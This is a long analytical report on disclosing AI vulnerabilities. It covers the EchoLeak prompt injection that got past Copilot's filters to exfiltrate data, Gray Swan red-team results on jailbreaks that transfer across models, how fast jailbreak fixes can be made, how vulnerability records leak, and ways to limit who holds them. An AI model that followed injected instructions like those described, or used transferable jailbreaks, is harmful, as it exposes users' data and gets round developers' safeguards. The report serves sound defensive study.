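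The attack exploited flaws in both the model, which followed a stranger's instructions, and the code around it, which let the data out. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, a rule that removed outside links and a list of permitted websites, but the attack got past all three.

Aim reported the flaw privately. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the complete fix to May. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft made the fix centrally, so customers did not have to install anything. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, so this spared many security teams the work of patching.

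Goldman writes that the repair took five months, which Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss called very slow for a flaw of this kind. He said it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new type of problem to them. Aim chose to wait, although a 90-day deadline would have expired by 1 May at the latest, quite possibly before the repair was complete.

Reddy and Gujral conclude that coordinated disclosure prevented harm. That is plausible, but it is unclear whether anyone else would have found the flaw before it was fixed. Aim's researchers had spent about three months reverse-engineering the product. Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers.

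It is harder to judge whether Microsoft should have warned customers before the fix. A company that knew of the danger could have stopped using Copilot on outside email, and in Arora and colleagues' model the best secrecy period is shorter when users can protect themselves. But warning 10,000 businesses is close to publishing the flaw, and even a bare instruction to keep outside email away from Copilot would have shown attackers where to look.

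Customers may also be unable to see an attack on a hosted service. *ShadowLeak*, a similar flaw, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to Gmail. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the service itself would have sent out the stolen data, so monitoring on the user's computer could have missed it. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August, much faster than Microsoft fixed EchoLeak.

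Once a central fix works, publishing the details does little harm to that service's customers and can help other vendors. Gruss told Goldman he hoped those vendors would "wake up", because he suspected their agents had the same weakness. If he was right, those agents' users were exposed from the day Aim published. Aim also had a commercial interest in the warning, because it sold protection to companies with such agents.

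Gruss traced the problem to a design in which agents process trusted and untrusted text together. Microsoft's fix closed one route but left that design unchanged. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another way to take data out of Copilot. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the attack combined three bugs and required the victim to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Microsoft again fixed the service centrally, and said it had published its record of the vulnerability only for transparency. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* gives the same reason for publishing a record of another Copilot flaw that year.

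### Model behaviour and released weights

A programmer can't fix a weakness in a model's behaviour by correcting a faulty line of code. The developer can instead retrain the model on examples of the attack, or add classifiers, smaller AI systems that block suspicious requests and answers. Both methods rely on new attacks resembling what the developer has already seen. An attacker who changes the wording enough may get through, as Nasr and colleagues did with most of the defences they attacked.

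The developer of a hosted model can at least replace it everywhere, but one that has released a model's weights cannot delete the copies people have downloaded, even if it publishes a better version. Other companies may also have built products on the old version. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, which developers have adapted for medical use. The owner of such a product may not know which version it contains, so the researchers recommend a bill of materials that lists the origin of every model and data set.

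Lohn and Hoffman compare systems that nobody can patch with software that its vendor no longer supports. In 2017 the WannaCry attack hit Britain's National Health Service particularly hard because the service still relied on old Windows XP machines with a known flaw. The comparison is useful for a company that runs an old model in its own assistant. The company can switch to a newer model, add a filter or remove a tool, but only if somebody tells it about the weakness. These fixes don't help if the attacker runs the model on their own computer, because they can keep the old version and leave out the filter.

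After a Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues released 95 successful attacks on Qwen, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They chose attacks that had not worked on any closed model, which limited the danger to users of services such as ChatGPT and Claude. This gave less protection to anyone running an agent on that version of Qwen, because Alibaba cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

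### Attacks that work on several models

An earlier Gray Swan competition, held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025, produced much more data. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts, or roughly one in 29, succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

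The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that a single attempt made a model break its rules in 20% to 60% of the settings. With ten attempts, the share approached 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

Some attacks could be reused with hardly any changes. One template, in which an attacker replaced only the harmful task, worked in 58% of the settings on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. Attacks that beat the more resistant models also tended to work on the others, and this pattern may have lasted longer than the percentages.

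Dziemian and colleagues measured this pattern in the later competition by replaying attacks on models other than the ones that participants had attacked:

| Model on which the attack first worked | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant | 44% to 81%, depending on the model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the least resistant | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

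Only 44 attacks had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, so the top row is based on a small sample. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. Even so, at a rate of 44% to 81%, an average attack from that group would work on four to eight of ten other models.

A record of a successful attack on the best-defended model can be the most dangerous one to leak. That model's developer may fix the flaw within days, but the record will still be useful against competitors' models that are easier to fool. If a company buys the safest model available, tests it carefully and publishes its report, it could expose companies that use less safe models and haven't tested them carefully.

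Every developer whose system has the weakness needs notice before the details come out, which makes it harder to keep an embargo short. Suppose ten developers each have an 80% chance of finishing a repair within 30 days, independently. The chance that all ten finish is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If any of them miss the deadline, whoever coordinates the embargo has to choose between waiting for the slowest developer and publishing while its users are still exposed.

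Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on the downloadable ones, and gave the UK and US government institutes the full set. A developer would therefore not automatically receive an attack found on a competitor's closed model, even if the attack also worked on the developer's own model. Gray Swan partly addresses this by offering to test models against the wider collection on request. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would go further by notifying every affected developer at once.

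Warnings about a flaw also have to reach the owners of affected systems. The provider of the shop's model can improve the model, but only the shop knows that its assistant can issue refunds. The shop does not need the exact prompt to protect itself. A warning that its model currently follows instructions hidden in support tickets would be enough reason to suspend automatic refunds for a week.

### What CSET expected in 2022

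Lohn and Hoffman expected fixes for machine learning systems to be slower and less complete than software patches. Most of their evidence came from image classifiers, which people can fool by adding faint patterns to a picture. The winning defence in one competition reduced a model's accuracy from 79% to 62% and required extra training on over a billion images, yet attacks still worked more than half the time. They also described how OpenAI found a bug that affected GPT-3 but decided it was not serious enough to justify retraining the model, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

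They expected responsibility to move from vendors to users, because when a vendor cannot repair a model, its customers have to decide how much risk to accept. They advised telling users as well as vendors about weaknesses, and putting more effort into measures that reduce the damage. They were concerned about a British government policy of not disclosing flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", since the same reasoning could keep users of many AI systems uninformed.

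EchoLeak fits only half of the forecast. The repair was slow and took two attempts, but responsibility stayed with Microsoft, whose customers could not have fixed the service themselves. The forecast fits the shop better, because the shop cannot retrain its rented model but does set its own refund limit.

Gray Swan's results show that many attacks work on language models from different companies. This weakens one of Lohn and Hoffman's reasons for publishing working examples. In 2022 they saw less risk in doing so than with ordinary software, because they considered attacks on machine learning unreliable in practice and often specific to one user's model. Their other reason still holds, because an owner often cannot tell whether a system is vulnerable without trying the attack. A private message to affected owners could let them test their systems without giving the attack to everyone.

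### Identifiers and severity scores

Software vendors and their customers use shared labels to coordinate repairs. A publicly recorded flaw can receive a CVE number, a CWE category for the type of weakness, and a CVSS score that rates its severity from 0 to 10. A security team can then search its systems for the affected version and install the most urgent patches first.

Bieringer and colleagues think that applying this system to AI is "doomed to fail", for several reasons:

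- Nearly every model is open to the known types of attack, so a record that a model is vulnerable to prompt injection tells its owner very little. They would rather record which weaknesses attackers actually use.
- There can be hundreds of ways to carry out an attack, and incidents may occur query by query. A process that involves engineers, lawyers and press officers for every record would be overwhelmed.
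- The model and its data are often trade secrets, so outsiders may be unable to reproduce the problem.
- The same model serves many purposes. A vision system that confuses red with green is dangerous in a self-driving car and nearly harmless at a supermarket checkout that identifies apples.

The supermarket example is a problem for any severity score based only on the model. A jailbreak that makes a model ignore its instructions might deserve a low score in an assistant that recommends shoes, but a high one after the shop connects the assistant to the refund tool.

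EchoLeak shows that the existing system can handle some AI flaws, though awkwardly. It received a CVE number, and the vulnerability database GCVE lists it under CWE-74, a category for programs that fail to neutralise special elements in text before passing it on. That category fits SQL injection well, but an emailed attack on a language model can consist of ordinary words, so there may be no special elements to neutralise.

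The scores were less consistent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. For SearchLeak, Microsoft's score was the lower of the two, at 6.5 compared with the database's 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft still labelled SearchLeak critical. Two cases are too few to show that raters disagree more about AI than about other software, but a customer comparing these scores would have learned little about which flaw was worse.

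Anthropic has drafted a separate scale, from 0 to 4, for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It adds up four ratings: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A technique that a trusted finder keeps confidential can score zero on the last rating, while a public one gets the maximum, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity. Anthropic can also raise the level if a repair is unlikely soon, a factor that is not obvious from CVSS-style records of a flaw and its patch.

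The scale would not help the shop much. A wording that produces false refunds would probably rank at the bottom, because it doesn't give anyone a new ability to hack computers.

For attacks without a ready fix, Bieringer and colleagues suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches. Developers could use each batch to harden the next version of their models and would have time to restrict access. To protect trade secrets, whoever finds a problem could show its cause on a public model instead of the original. Both ideas would make reports more useful to other developers and, for the same reason, to attackers. A batch would also contain many working attacks.

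### How fast safeguards can be repaired

Google and its critics disagree about whether developers can fix jailbreaks quickly enough for a disclosure process to make sense. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks and prompt injections in themselves. Google does pay for attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data, so a flaw like EchoLeak could qualify. Google regards fixing the other jailbreaks and prompt injections as long-term work.

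Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. When they tried Google's reporting tools, they could report the answer a jailbreak had produced but found no way to describe the method behind it.

*Rapid Response* (2024) supports their view on speed. It tested a filter trained on many generated variations of a few observed jailbreaks. The filter substantially reduced the success of similar jailbreaks and some unfamiliar ones, while blocking only modestly more harmless requests. But the test used a fixed benchmark, so it is less clear how well the filter would work against attackers who keep adapting to it.

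A more recent example is the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the new classifier the company trained to block the jailbreak Amazon had found. The US government issued its order on 12 June, and Anthropic announced the repair 18 days later. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

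Eighteen days is well within a 30-day embargo. But nobody could use Fable 5 during those days, and Anthropic had the government's attention, so an ordinary report might take longer to resolve. The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report and does not measure how long an attacker who knows about the new classifier would need to find another technique. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

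The repaired classifier also flags more harmless programming requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably innocent, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. Widening this margin is a quick way to stop a new attack, but narrowing it again takes care. When Fable 5's biology classifier blocked too much legitimate research, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting its rules, consulting experts, retraining it and checking that it still caught dangerous requests. A developer facing a short deadline may well start with an overly broad filter and leave its customers to deal with the false alarms.

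Google and its critics may both be right, because they are describing different repairs. Blocking a known technique can take weeks or less, but making a model resist unreported techniques takes much longer. For an embargo to work, the developer only needs to block the known technique and its obvious variations.

Resistance to jailbreaks improves over time. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for certain kinds of malicious request, the newer one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes the time needed for a jailbreak rising from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. This is probably the same comparison, since seven hours is 42 times ten minutes. He attributes such gains to engineering effort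 and finds only a weak link between them and a model's capability. If he is right, a developer that is slow to fix jailbreaks may be putting too little effort into it.

Seven hours is a large improvement but still a short time. If an expert can find a new universal jailbreak in a working day, keeping an old one secret does little to stop other experts. Secrecy still stops people who could copy a prompt but not devise one. That is a reason to withhold a jailbreak prompt even after one developer has blocked it, since it may still work on another developer's model.

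There is much less evidence about how long a safeguard repair lasts than about how quickly a developer can make one. Gray Swan's recurring competitions could help measure how long repairs last if the organisers replayed earlier successful attacks against a repaired system, then recorded how many attempts participants needed to find a variation that worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week Gray Swan bounty on prompt injections against agent software that people already use, which would be a more realistic setting for this than the simulations in earlier rounds.

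## How far vulnerability records travel, and whether they stay restricted

Until a repair works, a vulnerability record stays secret only if everyone who holds a copy protects it. If a jailbreak has no lasting repair, they may have to protect the record for years. For example, the shop's red team has written down the exact messages that produce an improper refund, and several organisations have good reason to ask for that document.

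### The path of one record

Suppose the testing firm emails its full report to the shop, and everyone who passes it on sends the same file. The numbers below are invented, but none of the steps is unusual:

| Who receives the report | Copies this adds | Total so far | Needs the exact messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The testing firm | The tester's laptop and the firm's file server | 2 | Yes |
| Two managers at the shop | The firm's sent email and two inboxes | 5 | No, unless they do the repair |
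| The shop's ticket system | The ticket and emails to four developers | 10 | Yes |
| A bug bounty platform | The platform's database and the download of an outsider who checks the repair | 12 | Yes |
| The model's provider | The support desk and the safety team's tracker | 14 | Yes |
| The insurer | The broker's inbox and the insurer's file | 16 | No |
| A regulator | The regulator's case file and the shop's record of what it sent | 18 | No |

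Eight parties now hold the report, or nine if another company hosts the ticket system. Nightly backups could double the number of copies, and the backup copies would remain if a developer deleted the ticket. The managers, broker, insurer and regulator want to know what could go wrong, how much it could cost and whether the shop has fixed it, but none of them has to repeat the attack.

Each extra holder adds a chance of a leak. If every holder has the same chance p of leaking the record in a year, and the leaks are independent, then for n holders over t days:

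chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t/365)

With p at 5%, the results are:

| Holders | During a 30-day repair | Over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3% | 14% |
| 9 | 3.7% | 37% |

The 5% is a guess, and real leaks are not independent, since several holders may use the same email service. Still, having fewer holders helps the shop, and a quick repair helps even more. Once the refund service rejects unknown cards, a thief who obtains the report can't use it against the shop, although the same messages may work on another shop's assistant.

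### Copies that the law requires

The shop can decide whether to involve a bounty platform. Companies have less choice about reports to governments, and four sets of rules differ a good deal in what they ask for:

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of products with digital elements | Reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited a flaw, or a severe security incident | 24 hours |
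| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident, such as a death | 15 days, or less for the gravest incidents |
| China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products | Providers of those products | Learning of a flaw | 48 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

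Of the four rules, only the Chinese one applies to a flaw that a tester has found but nobody has exploited. The shop might never have to report a flaw under any of them, but its suppliers might have to.

The Cyber Resilience Act would cover a product such as the plugin behind the shop's chat window. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the maker must follow its early warning with a full notification within 72 hours of learning of the problem. For an exploited flaw, it must also submit a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. These duties began on 11 September 2026.

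ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the single platform that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs for these reports. The maker picks the national incident response team responsible for it, and that team and ENISA normally see the report at the same time. The team then passes the report to its counterparts in other member states where the product is available, so a report about a plugin on sale throughout the EU could reach 27 national teams. The team also gives some of the information to the authorities that enforce product rules. Up to 21 of the maker's registered representatives can open the report too.

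More than 50 security specialists objected to this arrangement in an open letter in October 2023, while the law was still a draft. They warned that dozens of government bodies would gain access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which thieves would want to steal and intelligence agencies might use for spying. They also warned that researchers might become more reluctant to report what they found. The letter's signers wanted companies to report flaws within 72 hours of a fix becoming public. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, says the list has defensive value but calls it "an extraordinary target" in the wrong hands.

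The final law kept the 24-hour limit but addressed part of the objection by allowing delays in sharing. In exceptional circumstances, the national team that first receives a notification can delay passing it to other countries, including at the maker's request. If the maker states that one of the legal conditions applies, ENISA at first receives only part of the notification. The Commission specified the conditions in a delegated act in December 2025. The delay limits how many governments hold the details, but the first national team still has them, so it would not reassure anyone who distrusts that team's government.

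The platform is less dangerous than a complete list of unfixed flaws would be. Besides severe incidents, it accepts only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and the 72-hour notification requires general information and an initial assessment. Someone who stole the reports would mostly learn about flaws that at least one attacker already knows, but the theft could still do harm by spreading them to many more attackers. ENISA plans to accept voluntary reports of other flaws in a later phase, which would help companies that want to warn several countries at once but would also make the platform a more valuable target.

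ENISA requires users to log in with a second factor, and it had national teams, manufacturers and others test the platform before launch. It will review the platform periodically and test it again "as necessary". How often that should be is unclear, as it is for the systems the platform protects.

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report certain harms: a death or serious injury, serious damage to property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Hiring software such as McHire is high-risk, but a customer-service assistant ordinarily is not. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules, so an owner has to check which date applies. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose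 models have separately had to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

China's rules, in force since September 2021, come closest to what the European critics feared. Providers must tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a flaw in their product within 48 hours, whether or not a fix exists. The ministry's platform forwards reports to the national computer emergency centre and to a notification centre under the police ministry. The rules also forbid anyone to share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the affected product's maker. The reports collected this way can include flaws that no attacker has found.

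SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to publish safety documents about their most powerful models. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A reader could therefore learn that a developer tested for jailbreaks and withheld the working prompts. But the developer chooses what to redact, so Swire's warning that a company may present commercial secrecy as security applies here too.

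### Whether closed circles hold

Swire's argument for sharing details inside a closed group assumes that its members keep them there. That assumption failed in a well-documented case at HackerOne, the bug bounty company. An employee had access to its vulnerability database from 4 April to 23 June 2022 and contacted seven customers outside the platform, according to The Stack. The employee presented other people's findings as new and asked for rewards. Vumetric's *Rogue HackerOne employee steals bug reports to sell on the side* (2022) reports that some customers paid. *Unfaithful HackerOne employee steals bug reports to claim additional bounties* (Paganini, 2022) quotes the company's finding that the employee acted "for personal gain".

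The employee certainly misused the reports in this case, but to defraud finders and customers. The accounts describe approaches to the companies that had the flaws, but no sale to attackers. An employee with the same access and worse intentions could have sold the reports to criminals, who would not have contacted the companies before attacking them.

HackerOne learned of the theft because a customer became suspicious of an outside report that resembled one it had already received through the platform. HackerOne noted that such duplicates are common, but the customer doubted that this one was a coincidence. Linux maintainers now expect several people to find the same flaw within a day, so that doubt would be harder to justify today, and a stolen report can easily pass for an independent discovery.

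F5 makes the BIG-IP products that many large organisations use to manage and protect network traffic. In a filing to investors, it said that an outside intruder had kept long-term access to the systems where it develops BIG-IP. The intruder took parts of the source code and information about undisclosed vulnerabilities that F5 was still working on. RH-ISAC, a group through which retailers and hotels share threat information, reports in *F5 States Threat Actors Accessed Undisclosed BIG-IP Flaws and Source Code* that F5 discovered the breach on 9 August 2025 and delayed announcing it at the request of the US Department of Justice.

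F5 announced the theft on 15 October and released patches the same day, according to CERT-EU (2025), the security team for the EU's own institutions. For at least 67 days before that, the thief could have had descriptions of flaws that customers did not know about and could not patch. The delay gave F5 time to write the patches, but it also kept customers from deciding for themselves whether to take a BIG-IP system off the internet.

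F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* says the company knew of no undisclosed flaws that were critical or let an attacker run code remotely, and no reports of attacks using any undisclosed flaw. One flaw made public on 15 October turned out to be worse than F5 had thought. BeyondMachines reports that F5 first classed it as a flaw that could stop the product working. In March 2026, after evidence of attacks, F5 reclassified it as one that lets an outsider run commands. Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in F5 BIG-IP Access Policy Manager* rates its severity 9.8 out of 10, and the GCVE database lists it as exploited from 27 March 2026.

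No public evidence connects the theft with these attacks. Misuse of the stolen records is plausible, but the attackers could also have worked from the patch. They had more than five months to study it, and Silvanovich thinks an attacker with today's AI models needs almost no time for that. Before the reclassification, an owner who restricted only the records of flaws rated critical would have left the record of this flaw unrestricted.

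It is also unclear whether details of flaws shared through Microsoft's partner programme stay restricted. Microsoft gives security companies these details shortly before it releases patches, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. In July 2025 attackers broke into organisations around the world through SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft traced the earliest attempts to 7 July, the day before it released its first patches. Later that month Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a partner had leaked the details.

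A leak was a reasonable suspicion because partners had received information in the preceding two weeks. But attackers could also have been alerted by a hacking contest in May, where a researcher demonstrated the attack and so showed that SharePoint was worth searching for flaws. The first patches were also incomplete, so attackers could study them and find a way round. In August Microsoft said that partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China, would no longer get sample attack code in advance. They would instead get a written description when the patches came out. This precaution did not establish that a partner had leaked anything. Under the change, customers of the affected partners may have to wait longer for protection.

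In January 2024 an intruder reached a system of the US cybersecurity agency CISA that held security assessments of chemical sites. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, one set of documents recorded which dangerous chemicals a site held, in what quantity and in what kind of container. Others described the site's weaknesses, the location of its security features, and its fences, locks and alarms. These records would be very useful to someone planning a theft or an attack.

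The intruder installed a hidden control program on an Ivanti remote-access device and used it several times over two days. CISA found no sign that the intruder had gone beyond that device or taken any data. The agency had encrypted the files, and the intruder's type of access did not extend to the keys. Misuse of the documents was feared but not shown. Even so, the number of people and organisations potentially affected made the intrusion a major incident under federal law.

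CISA's letter to the chemical companies was dated 20 June, almost five months after the agency found the intruder (CISA, 2024). A company told in January could have moved a camera or changed a lock in February. Congress had let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, six months before the intrusion, but the assessments stayed on the system.

Like the published breaches of AI systems, these cases are a skewed sample, so they can't show how often restricted groups leak records. They are still evidence against assuming that a restricted record is secret, since HackerOne took 80 days to cut off its employee's access.

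### Test reports in AI services

An employee can unintentionally create another holder of the refund report by pasting it into an AI service to get a one-page summary for the insurer. An experiment by the industrial security company Dragos gives some idea of where the text could go. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that from July to November the company sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained unique web links and working login keys for empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use the keys, so any use would suggest a leak, and Dragos could tell which prompt the keys had come from.

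*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), written by Dragos's chief research officer, reports the company's finding that attackers had broken into three companies that run AI models for others. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 keys. They tried some of the keys within hours, looked for more credentials and attempted to create their own user accounts. The three companies were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

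Many services offer a setting called zero data retention. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that under this setting, services do not routinely store a prompt after processing it. Some of the stolen prompts were sent with this setting, which can't stop an intruder from copying a request while the server is processing it.

Other leaks needed no intruder. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) describes a marketplace that passes each request to the seller with the lowest price. A seller could switch on logging and keep the customer's prompts. The sellers Dragos traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to a test server Dragos had set up. A customer who used the marketplace to summarize a vulnerability report could have given the whole report to a stranger.

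One Chinese AI developer's systems also extracted links from more than half the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. Dragos did not name the developer. Responding to a report by OpenRouter, the Chinese company MiniMax said its security monitoring had recorded links from some requests and opened some of them automatically. It said it had found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties, had switched the system off on the routes concerned and had deleted the recorded links. Automatic scanning, though less alarming than theft, could still expose a test report, because a private link may be enough to open it.

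OpenRouter forwards customers' requests to many such companies. It reports in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it responded to the findings by removing three providers and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the access points for particular models. Some of these steps were precautions. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is adapting Dragos's method so it can repeat the checks.

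The experiment probably understates the risk for test reports in one respect. Trying a stolen key reveals the theft, but a thief can read the messages that trick a refund tool and use them against the shop without touching anything Dragos could trace. In another respect, the experiment may overstate the risk, because Dragos used a wide range of services, and a shop that sends its prompts straight to the company running the model has fewer intermediaries. Dragos considers that the least exposed way to use a hosted model, though a breach or a data-sharing agreement could still reveal the text.

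A shop can avoid the problem by running a model on its own computer. Dragos's cheapest example of a complete machine costs $6,950, and the company thinks most teams should run models locally only for their most sensitive work. Writing the insurer's page by hand would take the shop perhaps an hour.

### Measures that reduce the risk, and their costs

The easiest measure is to split the record in two. A short summary covers the harm, the severity, the date of the repair and the person to contact. A technical annex contains the account set-up, the messages and the success rate. If the shop sends only the summary to its managers, the broker, the insurer and the regulator, the full steps stay with the testing firm, the developers, the model's provider and whoever checks the repair. The shop has to keep the two documents consistent, and an insurer that wants proof of a repair may not accept a summary.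 The insurer could watch a demonstration instead if it does not need to keep the file.

The shop can also let people read the annex on its own system instead of sending files. It can then see who opened the document and withdraw access later. But readers can still take screenshots, and engineers at the model's provider may refuse to use a customer's system for every report. Keeping all the documents in one place also means an intruder could take everything at once. Encryption reduces this last risk if the keys are kept elsewhere, as CISA's were. It would not have stopped HackerOne's employee, whose job gave access to the reports. Limiting each person to the cases they work on and checking for unusual reading helps more against insiders.

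Sharing labels tell recipients how far a document may go. The usual set is the Traffic Light Protocol, which the international association of incident response teams, FIRST, maintains:

| Label | Who may see the document | What the shop might mark this way |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The exact messages, sent to two engineers at the model's provider |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The technical annex |
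| AMBER | Those people and the organisation's clients who need it | A warning to the plugin's maker, which has to alert its customers |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community | A general description of the attack, for other retailers |
| CLEAR | Anyone | A notice that the shop has fixed a flaw in its refund system |

CERT-EU's notice about F5 is labelled CLEAR, which makes sense for advice to install a patch. A label takes almost no effort to add and prevents honest mistakes, such as an engineer posting the annex in a company-wide chat. It does not stop a thief or override a law that requires a report. If every document is labelled RED, people soon stop paying attention to the label.

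An expiry date limits how much an intruder can find. The shop could require outside recipients to delete the annex 30 days after the repair and confirm the deletion in writing, though copies may remain in their backups. The shop would keep one encrypted copy for replaying the attack after updates. Deletion becomes a problem if someone needs the old record, for example because the flaw returns or a regulator asks what the shop knew. Some records must also be kept for a legal minimum period, such as the five years for redacted material under SB 53.

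Holding less information can make it harder to warn people. CISA had no authority to collect contact details for the workers whom chemical companies submitted for terrorist vetting, so the intrusion could not expose those details. But CISA then had to ask the companies to pass on its warning, and they could refuse. The shop should therefore keep a list of who received each record, even after the record is gone.

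Dragos's method also works as an alarm. The shop could put a different unused key or web link in each copy of the annex. If someone tries the one in the broker's copy, the shop knows that copy leaked and can suspend automatic refunds. The alarm would miss a careful thief who left the key or link alone. Keys give fewer false alarms than links, because security software may open a link automatically.

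A tester who has agreed to stay silent may still want credit for a finding, or protection against a company that later denies having received it. A cryptographic commitment can help without revealing the details:

1. The tester finishes the report, m, and chooses a long random number, r.
2. A program combines them and computes a hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character: c = H(r, m).
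3. The tester publishes c, with the date.
4. When the embargo ends, the tester publishes m and r. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it gives c.

The random number r keeps an attacker from finding the sentence by guessing. Without it, an attacker could list a million likely sentences about refund tools, hash each one and look for a match, which takes an ordinary computer about a second. If r is 256 bits long, the attacker would also have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ values for each sentence, which no computer can do.

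The commitment proves that the tester had this exact report on that date, but not that the report is true, that the flaw is serious or that the shop received it. Proving receipt would require the shop to sign c when the report arrives. A dishonest tester could also publish commitments to a hundred different guesses and later open only the one that came true, so readers need to see how many commitments the tester has made. If expiry rules delete the last copy of the report or of r, nobody can open the commitment.

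Proving that a flaw is real without revealing it requires a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets others verify a statement without learning anything else. Researchers have built such proofs for flaws in ordinary programs. For the shop's assistant, the proof would have to cover every step of the model's calculation, which takes far more computing, and the provider keeps the model's weights private. In practice, an independent tester can instead repeat the attack and publish only a signed statement confirming the result, though the tester then also has a copy of the record.

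## What disclosure costs the owner

The shop could lose money because of its refund report even if no thief ever saw it. Customers might leave after hearing about the flaw, a government might order the service offline, or a lawyer might use the report in court. Researchers have used share prices to measure the damage to reputation, at least for large software companies. Evidence about interrupted service and legal trouble comes mostly from a few well-documented cases.

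### Share prices after a vulnerability announcement

An event study estimates how much a piece of news moved a company's shares. Researchers take the share's actual return on the day and subtract the return that the market's movement would have predicted:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return and M is the return on the whole market that day. Researchers estimate α and β from how the share moved in the months before the news. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2, so the share usually moves 1.2% when the market moves 1%. If the market falls 1% on the day of an announcement, the share would be expected to fall 1.2%. If it falls 1.8% instead, the abnormal return is −0.6%.

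*An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) applied this method to 147 announcements about the products of 18 software vendors. On average, a vendor's shares fell about 0.6% on the day of the announcement. An earlier version of the paper gave the average loss as $0.86 billion per announcement, mainly because some of the vendors were so large. For a company worth £100 million, a 0.6% fall is £600,000.

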